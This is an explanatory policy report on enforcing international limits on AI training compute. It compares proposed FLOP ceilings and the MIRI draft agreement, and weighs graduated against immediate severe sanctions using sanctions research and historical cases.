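# Graduated Sanctions for Enforcing Limits on AI Training Compute

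## What compute limits are and what sanctions can be asked to do

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the total computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to set such a ceiling, because they think the most powerful future models could cause a catastrophe that no state can prevent alone. Any such agreement needs a way to respond when a state breaks it. One common proposal is graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start small and rise in steps if a violation continues or repeats. Governments have used sanctions for centuries, including against invasions and weapons programmes, with very uneven results. It is an open question whether such penalties would change how a state uses its computing power or only make the state poorer.

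### Why regulators count computation

An AI model gains its abilities through training, in which a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures hardware speed, as the number of these operations a machine does per second.

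Regulators use compute as a stand-in for what they care about, a model's capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss unanticipated failure modes. A FLOP count is available before the run starts. It also corresponds to physical objects, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a rough precedent from arms control. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a number the two sides could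 agree on without agreeing on which warhead designs were too dangerous.

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, lists four ways developers can get more out of a run that stays under the limit, including reusing parts of existing models and spending more computation when the model answers questions. Any fixed limit therefore needs regular revision. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let the head of its technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the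 change. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, a much more intrusive rule than a cap on chips.

### The proposed ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the ceilings in four proposals. Two come from the drafts already mentioned. The others are *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Ceiling on one training run | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Ceiling on the speed of a cluster |
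|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the second row's 10^25 as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, introduce it more loosely, as a figure that proposals often cite for an initial ceiling and that would bring closer scrutiny to anyone who crossed it.

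The highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10^24, which Scher and colleagues propose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by then. Their ceiling would therefore prohibit training runs of a size that many developers have already completed. They set it this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22. A ceiling of 10^27 would restrict only the largest projects.

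### How long a violation takes

The choice of ceiling also determines how much warning other states get. The standard yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. (An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware that matches one such chip.) Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that 40% of the rated speed does useful work. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips contribute 4 × 10^18, and dividing 10^24 by that figure gives 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same division fills in the rest:

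| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

These times are sensitive to assumptions about utilisation and arithmetic precision. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, rather than the table's five, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. The 16-chip case matters because their draft would leave clusters up to that size, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Under either set of assumptions, a cheat would need years with 16 chips but only days with 10,000. Hidden sites become hard to find below roughly 10,000 chips.

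The speed caps in the last two proposals matter because they could help other governments detect a violation early. Miotti and colleagues would limit any cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size takes eight years to reach their ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's looser cap, it takes less than ten months. A state that wanted to go faster would first have to break the speed cap by assembling a larger, more visible cluster, and other governments might notice that well before the run crossed the ceiling on total compute.

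Scher and colleagues set their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP below the level at which they expect danger from the algorithms of 2025, so a violator would normally have to keep training for some time after crossing it to gain anything worth the risk of a penalty. That extra time is uncertain, and it shortens as algorithms improve.

### What a sender can try to do

In *International Economic Sanctions*, the Federal Reserve economist Iacoviello (2025) describes sanctions as the withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of normal trade and financial relations to change another country's behaviour. The state or coalition that imposes sanctions is the sender, and the state they are imposed on is the target. Senders can restrict trade in goods, cut off banks and credit, or block access to a technology. A tariff may do similar damage, but it is usually meant to protect an industry or raise revenue.

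In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways to use a threat. Deterrence aims to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done. The sender announces the consequence and waits, indefinitely if necessary. The target complies by doing nothing, and can always claim it never wanted to act. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to make a state stop or undo what it is already doing. This is usually harder. The sender has to set a deadline, or the target can stall, and has to say clearly how much compliance is enough. The target also has to back down where others can see it.

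Enforcing a compute limit would involve both threats that deter and threats that compel. The prospect of sanctions might deter a government from starting a forbidden run. Once the run has started, sanctions would have to compel the government to halt it or, if it has finished, to delete the model. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would respond to violators first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, so deterrence would already have failed by the time those sanctions were imposed.

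Denial works differently from both. It makes the forbidden act impossible or slower, whatever the target decides, for example by withholding chips or disabling a data centre. The categories describe purposes, and a single measure can move between them. A ban on chip exports is deterrence while it is only a threat. If the sender imposes it and offers to lift it once a training run stops, it becomes compellence, and if the sender means to keep it regardless, it is denial. (The prospect of denial can itself deter, since a state has little reason to start a project that others can switch off.)

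### Three ways to judge the result

People who argue about whether sanctions "work" often have different results in mind. One is a concession, in which the target changes the disputed policy. Another is a constraint, in which the target keeps the policy but is less able to carry it out because it lacks money or parts. The third is a signal, from which others learn that the sender objects and what consequences they would face for a similar violation.

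Iacoviello separates political success, a change in the target's behaviour, from economic success, damage to its economy, and notes that senders can achieve one without the other. The League of Nations sanctions on Italy after its 1935 invasion of Ethiopia hurt the Italian economy but did not stop the war. Economic damage is useful only if it changes the target's mind, slows its programme or impresses someone else.

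In Iacoviello's judgement, American restrictions on China's access to advanced chipmaking technology are unlikely to end soon, whatever China does. They should therefore be judged by how much computing power China would have had without them, rather than by whether they win concessions. For a compute limit, such a constraint might be enough if it lasted, because a developer without enough chips can't exceed the limit. A signal alone would not stop a training run already in progress.

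### When a target gives way

A target will concede only if the expected cost of continuing the disputed policy exceeds the policy's value to it, and if it believes that compliance will bring relief. Governments forget the second condition more easily than the first. Iacoviello takes this second condition from a 1992 model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers.

A little algebra shows how the two fit together. Let V be the value of the policy to the target and C the damage that the sanctions would do. Let q be the probability that the target suffers this damage if it continues, and s the probability that it suffers the damage even if it complies. Continuing is then worth V − qC and complying is worth −sC, so the target does better by complying only if

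(q − s) × C > V.

Suppose V is 60, C is 100, q is 0.9 and s is 0.1. The left side is 80, and the target complies. If the target comes to suspect that the sender will keep the sanctions on regardless, and s rises to 0.4, the left side falls to 50 and the target refuses, even though the sanctions are as severe as before. If q and s are equal, even the most severe sanctions won't make the target comply.

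Each term in the inequality presents a difficulty when the dispute is over compute. q is limited by how well violations can be detected and by how long the sender can sustain sanctions, since they cost the sender too and a target may expect to outlast it. Third countries that keep trading with the target reduce C. V depends heavily on what a government believes about AI. A government that expects a superintelligent system to escape everyone's control sees little to gain from building one and needs little pressure, while a government that expects decisive military superiority may accept almost any economic loss. s may stay high after a violation because a state that has trained a forbidden model cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy, so the sender has a reason to keep the sanctions in place. The inequality also leaves out timing, which is a serious omission when 10,000 chips can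 reach the lowest ceiling in three days.

### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits training compute. Existing laws allow developers to exceed compute thresholds but impose duties on those who do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Even these rules rely on self-reported figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions, none of which has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

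The main recent step in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which caps the size of a training run. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (IANS) reports that the text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

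Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced less. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump as saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November Trump then announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would take place or how the two countries would apply them.

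Other initiatives have more members. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to establish an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). A France-led declaration, whose supporters include Canada, Japan and Norway, promises early warning of serious incidents, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding.

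National governments acting on their own have imposed the coercive measures now in force on AI hardware. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen talks ended, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rule restricts who can use the hardware but does not limit what anyone may train with it.

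## The case for penalties that rise in steps

Nobody has yet tried graduated sanctions on a state that broke a compute limit, so the case for them rests on draft agreements and on experience with villages that share pasture, regulated companies and governments that breach treaties. The most detailed draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt superintelligence development until the world can manage it safely.

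### How the MIRI draft would handle a violation

Under Article III, two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and act only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips and review training runs, and either Council member could veto its decisions.

The mildest responses are for runs that nobody is hiding. Under Article IV, the technical body can order a pause if a monitored model shows worrying abilities. A government that discovers a run above the ceiling must report and halt it, and the article sets no penalty for a run that ends this way. Article IX requires each government to punish individuals and organisations for restricted research in proportion to the severity of the offence. Scher and colleagues think these domestic penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the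 US Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

Article X relies on national intelligence services and whistleblowers, who can claim asylum, to find hidden activity. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

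Under Article XI, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the Council, which decides whether a violation occurred. The Council can then demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

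Protective Actions under Article XII include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A single member may take them on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first, as long as they are necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member should try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the action met these requirements.

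MIRI (2025), in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, describes penalties rising from sanctions to cyber interdiction, then to seizure or disablement of hardware. Article XII of the draft agreement is less specific. It places economic and diplomatic measures before Protective Actions, but lists cyber operations, seizure and military action without ranking them. Only the general requirement of proportionality would steer a government towards a cyberattack over an airstrike.

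### Non-members and states that leave

States that never join would start partway up the scale of penalties, because members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment whether or not they had tried to train anything. MIRI would also ban imports of their AI services. It would offer them reasons to join, including supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring.

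If a non-member started a forbidden project, members could take Protective Actions against it too. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, although many international lawyers reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. A non-member whose data centre was attacked would not be bound by the members' promise not to retaliate.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either send its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to Council-approved custody abroad or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that has decided to train a forbidden model therefore has little reason to give notice, since it would lose chips that it might keep by cheating or leaving without notice.

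Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a non-member bought enough chips to catch up with the leading signatories, they could then leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The long notice period in the MIRI draft is meant to disarm the departing state, while Finke's short one would let it resume development. Finke also warns that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves governments too little sovereignty, and the MIRI exit terms run that risk.

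### What the draft leaves open

The largest gap is that either of the two founding members can block an inspection of its own territory, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of both. The general rule of consensus also appears to let each veto a finding that it broke the agreement. If the United States suspected China, or the reverse, the formal procedure could stop after the five-day explanation, leaving the accuser to act alone.

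*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also by MIRI-linked writers, proposes a different arrangement. The draft, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a 15-member council with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so no accused state could block one by itself, although the United States and China might be less willing to join on those terms.

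The MIRI draft also has no schedule of penalties. It doesn't specify which sanctions apply to which breaches, how long to wait before moving up a step, or which emergencies allow a member to skip the lower steps. Members don't have to impose sanctions when the Council calls for them. The draft also doesn't specify when sanctions should end, though a member that uses force must state its conditions for stopping. A target gives in only if it expects relief, so economic sanctions need such conditions at least as much as military action does.

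Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Scher and colleagues offer their text as an example for negotiators and leave many details to later annexes. Researchers have also given enforcement institutions less attention than the technology for checking compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, distinguish the technical mechanisms from the institutions that settle disputes and punish violators, and study only the mechanisms.

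### Light first penalties on the village commons

The best-known evidence for starting with small penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries. In the communities that lasted, a first offender usually paid very little, while someone who kept breaking the rules paid more and might eventually lose access.

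The first fine was often too small to make cheating unprofitable. Ostrom thought it worked mainly by showing the offender and everyone else that the monitors were paying attention. This mattered because most users were willing to obey only as long as others did too. A light penalty also allowed for honest mistakes and kept the offender inside the group.

Dutch village records contain examples of such rules. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1621 rule from the commons of Exel that fined anyone with too many sheep 6 stuivers per extra animal for a first offence and double for a second, but left the third penalty open. At Raalterwoold in 1806, people who collected manure illicitly paid 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for each one after that. In Coevorden, a villager who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, and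 another if he had not branded them within eight days. After a third warning he lost the animals.

But such ladders were uncommon. De Moor and colleagues coded the rules of 24 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, and found a ratio of graduated sanctions of 0.07 in the Dutch records, 0.01 in the Spanish and zero in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no formal sanction. In England, where manorial courts rather than assemblies of users made the rules, 79% of rules had one. The researchers suggest that people who helped write the rules needed less punishment to follow them. They couldn't see informal penalties such as gossip or shunning in the archives, so light first responses may have been more common than the written rules imply. Even so, the study weakens the claim that formal ladders make commons last.

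### Companies and treaty breakers

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a similar idea for business regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades, and most cases end there. If a company resists, the regulator moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

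The pyramid is meant for a regulator that can't tell in advance which companies are acting in good faith. Treating a willing company harshly makes its managers resentful and less open about problems, while endless persuasion lets a cynical company exploit the regulator. Starting with mild measures gives each company a chance to show whether it will cooperate, and the prospect of a severe penalty later gives it a reason to take those measures seriously.

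In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches have causes other than a calculated decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the capacity to carry out its promises, or the required changes may take longer than the treaty allows. Punishment fixes none of these problems. Chayes and Chayes preferred transparency, dispute settlement and technical help, and thought coercive sanctions were too costly and too rarely usable to be the main tool.

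All three causes could arise under the MIRI draft. Its definition of a training run includes some large searches over model settings, so a developer and an inspector might disagree about which computations to add together. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including those in universities and small companies, and many governments would miss some. For breaches like these, asking a question and setting a deadline is a more sensible first response than an embargo.

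George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually comply and that enforcement is usually weak, but thought this was mainly because states prefer treaties that require little of them. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it moves a state from what it would have done otherwise. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter a state that would gain 1 by cheating, and 60 to deter a state that would gain 30.

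The depth of a compute limit depends on its ceiling. At 10^27 FLOP, most countries would give up nothing they were about to do. Under the MIRI ceiling of 10^24, the leading companies would have to abandon their main business plan. Scher and colleagues could answer that the agreement is shallower than it looks, because a government convinced of the danger would not want larger runs anyway. That is fair unless the government changes its mind, in which case the same ceiling becomes a very deep commitment and the Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argument applies in full.

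Their reply allows a light first penalty, but it rules out a series of penalties that doesn't end in a heavy one, or that lets a violator get what it wants before the heavier penalties apply.

### Four arguments for a ladder

The first argument is that mild penalties are more credible. Sanctions also harm the sender, and a government is more likely to carry out a threat that does it little harm. Suppose a harsh penalty would do 100 units of damage, but the target sees only a 10% chance that the sender will impose it. The expected damage is 10 units. A mild penalty that would do 15 units of damage, and that the target thinks is 90% likely, has an expected damage of 13.5. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same problem in agencies whose only sanction was to revoke a licence. This step was so drastic that the agencies could hardly ever take it, and companies knew this.

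A credible penalty can still be too small to deter. An expected loss of 13.5 will stop a state that would gain 10 from cheating, but not one that would gain 60. Against a more determined violator, the first step helps only if it makes the later ones more believable, for example because the sender has shown its evidence and won allies' support. The first step also gives the target time to adapt, which is one of the main reasons some people want severe penalties immediately.

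Penalties that rise in steps also limit the harm of a mistaken accusation. Inspectors may mistake a permitted workload for a banned one, or a rival may supply false intelligence. The accuser can withdraw a complaint or lift a trade restriction with modest damage done, but cannot undo a strike on a data centre that was serving hospitals. This argument is stronger the more often accusations would be wrong. The MIRI draft offers some protection through a five-day explanation period and a preference for trying economic measures before force, but its emergency exception removes some of that protection when decisions are most hurried.

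A third advantage is that the target can back down without appearing to give in. Under Article XI, a complaint goes to the accused government, the head of the technical body and the Council, and the draft doesn't require anyone to publish it. The government could halt the run, blame a contractor and call the episode a misunderstanding. Once another state has announced sanctions, halting the run looks like surrender. Holding penalties in reserve also gives the target a reason to stop, because it can still avoid further losses. If the sender has already imposed every penalty it can, only an offer of relief can change the target's calculation.

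The last argument concerns states that will break the rules anyway. Marginal deterrence means giving someone who commits a small offence a reason not to commit a larger one. The economist George Stigler illustrated its absence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) with a thief who loses a hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal five thousand.

Suppose a small breach of a compute limit is worth 1 to a government and a large one is worth 3, and that other states detect either with a probability of 50%. The government's expected result is its gain minus half the penalty:

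| Penalties | Small breach | Large breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for any breach | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 |
| 3 for a small breach, 8 for a large one | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 8 for any breach | 1 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

A flat penalty of 5 deters the small breach but not the large one, while the stepped penalties deter both. Defenders of severe punishment can fairly point out that a flat penalty of 8 also deters both.

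Stepped penalties work better than a flat one when a government values AI so highly that neither scheme will deter it completely. Suppose the small breach is worth 5 to it and the large one 7. Under the flat penalty of 8, its expected net gain is 1 from the small breach and 3 from the large one, so it chooses the large breach. Under the stepped penalties, its expected net gain is 3.5 from the small breach and 3 from the large one, so it chooses the small breach. For this to happen, the expected penalty has to rise by more than the gain does as the breach gets bigger. Here the gain rises by 2 and the expected penalty by 2.5.

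Some of that rise can come from detection, if larger breaches are more likely to be noticed. This is plausible for compute, since a larger run needs more chips or more time, which leaves more opportunities for a leak. In the original example, even the flat penalty of 5 would deter the large breach if other states were more than 60% likely to notice it.

Marginal deterrence requires penalties to rise with the size of the breach. Under MIRI's proposal, they rise mainly with persistence, as members turn to harsher measures when milder ones have failed. Article II also counts any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run 10% over the ceiling could meet the same legal test for Protective Actions as one a thousand times over it. Scher and colleagues have a reason for this, since nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.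 But a violator who takes the rule literally faces little extra penalty for training a bigger model. Negotiators could fix this by listing milder responses for runs just above the ceiling.

### From villagers and companies to rival states

The villagers Ostrom studied dealt with one another for life, and one extra sheep did not ruin the pasture, so a community could forgive a first offence and see whether it happened again. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think superintelligence must not be built even once. But their ceiling on training compute includes a safety margin, so a run slightly over it should still be correctable if other states learn of it in time. A higher ceiling would leave a smaller margin and so less room to forgive a violation.

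The villagers also had courts above them. In the Netherlands, local judicial authorities dealt with criminal offences, and higher courts with the severe ones. Companies face regulators who can close a factory and whose orders the state enforces. In both settings, someone could impose the top penalty and withstand the offender's retaliation. Nobody has that power over the United States or China. The last steps of the MIRI ladder are cyberattacks and military strikes, which risk war when used against a nuclear-armed state. If the threat of the top penalty is not believable, the lower penalties lose much of the deterrent force that Ayres and Braithwaite expected it to give them.

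Smaller countries are more like regulated companies. If the United States and China agreed, they could cut off most of a country's supply of advanced chips and much of its trade, and few governments could do the same to them. The comparison with villagers fits these countries less well. The lasting communities Ostrom studied let most users help change the rules, whereas under Article XIV of the MIRI draft ordinary members can only recommend amendments, which the two Council members may ignore. Findings about companies apply best to actual companies, because each would still have a government above it that could use the whole pyramid, from a warning to the loss of a licence.

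Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies against an urgent common threat. The Chayes approach is reasonable among states that see AI as such a threat, because most breaches would be accidents or the work of disobedient companies. It is much less suited to a government that has stopped believing in the threat or fears a rival more. That government would be the most dangerous violator, and a polite request for clarification would mainly alert it that others had noticed the breach.

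Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since material penalties on them would be minor. If so, the most important step against the United States or China would be a public finding that it had cheated, much as Ostrom's small fines worked by making violations public. Under the MIRI draft, the Council would have to make that finding, and the accused government would have a seat on the Council. The other government could still publish its evidence, but third countries would have to decide which of two rivals to believe.

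## The case for severe penalties at the start

The time between two steps of a graduated sanctions scheme lets a violator back down, but it also lets the violator prepare for the next step. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), who are among the most experienced sanctions researchers, think that targets mostly prepare. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, under the heading "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw", they advise governments to start with the heaviest penalties they can manage. Their evidence comes from wars, coups and weapons programmes rather than AI, but the argument applies to any agreement that responds to a breach in stages.

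### How a target adapts

A government under sanctions looks first for other suppliers and customers. If it saw the sanctions coming, it can rely for a while on stockpiles of goods and foreign currency. Domestic substitutes take longer to develop and are often worse or more expensive, but the country imposing sanctions can't easily take them away. Iacoviello cites China's investment in chipmaking since the American export controls as an example.

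Evasion also takes time to organise, because evaders have to set up front companies, find banks that will handle the payments and buy ships that don't depend on Western insurers. Saeed Ghasseminejad and Behnam Ben Taleblu warn in *Five Lessons Learned From Sanctions on Iran for the Ukraine Crisis* (The National Interest, 2022) that waivers and long wind-down periods give a target this time. The new routes are usually worse than the old ones, so adaptation reduces the harm from sanctions without removing it. Matvos and Neiman (2026) found in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* that sanctioned banks often kept their access, but through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries.

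Third countries often help the target of sanctions because they profit from the trade. *The geometry of inconvenience and perverse equilibria in trade networks* (2025) describes governments that voiced support for sanctions while their firms kept trading with the target. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) point out in *The Economics of Sanctions* that Turkey became one of the main exporters of chips to Russia in 2022 and 2023, although it made none itself. Researchers call a country that props up a target a black knight. In the cases Hufbauer and colleagues collected, sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average with a black knight and less than six without one.

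A slow start may also persuade the target that the sender lacks resolve. A sender willing to bear the cost of heavy sanctions has an obvious reason to use them early, so a determined target may conclude from a light first penalty that nothing worse is coming. That conclusion can be wrong, since a sender may start slowly only because its allies need persuading, but a target that misreads the sender will still refuse to concede.

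### Four small steps against one large one

Suppose a target gives up a disputed policy once the annual pain from sanctions exceeds 6 units, and adaptation removes 40% of existing pain each year. The sender can inflict 10 units of pain in total, either all at once or in four yearly steps of 2.5. If it uses yearly steps, 1.5 units remain from the first step in the second year and the new step adds 2.5, for a total of 4.0.

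| Year | Pain from four yearly steps of 2.5 | Pain from 10 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

The pain from the four steps never reaches the target's limit of 6, even though the sender eventually imposes the same measures. If the sender could keep adding 2.5 every year, the pain would pass 6 in the seventh year but never exceed 6.25. Imposing 10 at once works immediately, but the pain exceeds the limit only in the first year, so a government that can hold out for twelve months will defeat that approach too.

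This target reacts only to the harm from the current year's sanctions. A government that plans ahead would add up the harm from the whole schedule. Suppose a forbidden project takes four years and yields a benefit worth 15 at the end, but nothing if the government abandons it early. The four steps of sanctions would do 16.8 in harm over those years. If the sender announces all four steps beforehand and the government believes it, the government never starts the project.

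If the sender announces only the first step, the target expects to lose 5.4 over the four years and goes ahead. A year later it learns about the other three steps. By then it has lost 2.5, and the remaining 14.3 is less than the prize, so it finishes the project. The same penalties deter the target when the sender credibly announces all of them at the start.

The schedule deters the target only if the target is fairly sure it will be carried out. If the target is certain of the first step but doubts the other three, it must think those three are at least 84% likely before the schedule deters it. An immediate sanction of 10 would cost the target 21.8 over four years, so the target would need to think it only 70% likely. A sender that threatens a heavier sanction can therefore be somewhat less credible and still deter the target.

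Announcing penalties also tells the target what to prepare for. If it can start adapting to all four steps on the day of the announcement, the later steps hurt less when they take effect. The yearly pain is then 2.5, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.2, for a total of 10.4, which makes the project worth pursuing again. Itskhoki and Ribakova describe the same trade-off in practice, where mild sanctions can signal that harsher ones may follow but also give the target time to build an "economic fortress". Threatening one large penalty has the same weakness if the sender makes the threat long before acting.

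The 40% rate is only an illustration, and real adaptation is uneven. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) estimates that a new sanction immediately cuts trade between sender and target by about 18%, and that the effect remains large for over a decade. Targets therefore adapt mainly by trading with others rather than by restoring trade with the sender.

### What past cases suggest about speed and order

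Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income in the successes and 1.6% in the failures. Where the sender wanted a major policy change outside the military field, the figures were 5.5% and 0.7%. The one exception was sanctions meant to stop a minor military adventure, which did more damage in the failures than in the successes. Successful episodes lasted an average of 4.4 years and failures 8.4.

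None of these figures measures how quickly a sender imposed its penalties. Failures would last longer even if speed made no difference, because success ends an episode, while governments often keep failing sanctions in place to avoid admitting defeat. The long, gradual cases may also be the hard ones. Disputes between former friends, for example, tend to be short and successful. Hufbauer and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that sanctions which drag on attract black knights (countries that aid the target), whose help prolongs them further. The data fit their advice, but they would also fit if only the size of the penalty and the stubbornness of the target mattered.

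Dursun Peksen makes a similar recommendation, based on the academic literature, in CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019). He advises those imposing sanctions to aim for major, immediate damage, especially to the groups that keep a leader in power, because such damage leaves the government less room to adjust.

Research on the order of sanctions suggests starting with finance. Iacoviello cites a 2025 working paper by Bayer, Gilch and Saidi, who found that financial sanctions imposed before trade sanctions work better than trade sanctions alone. Restrictions on credit and payments do damage quickly and can weaken an economy before trade restrictions begin. But some of the advantage may come from using two kinds of sanction rather than from their order. In older data from Hufbauer and colleagues, financial sanctions alone succeeded in 36% of cases, trade sanctions alone in 25%,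 and the two together in 40%.

### Italy, 1935 to 1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Within seven weeks the League of Nations had restricted loans, arms sales and exports of some raw materials to Italy, as well as imports from it. The League left out oil, the import Italy's army needed most, because member governments feared damage to their own economies and a wider war. In February 1936 a League committee estimated that a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to work, but the members never imposed one. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, in May, and the League dropped its sanctions in July.

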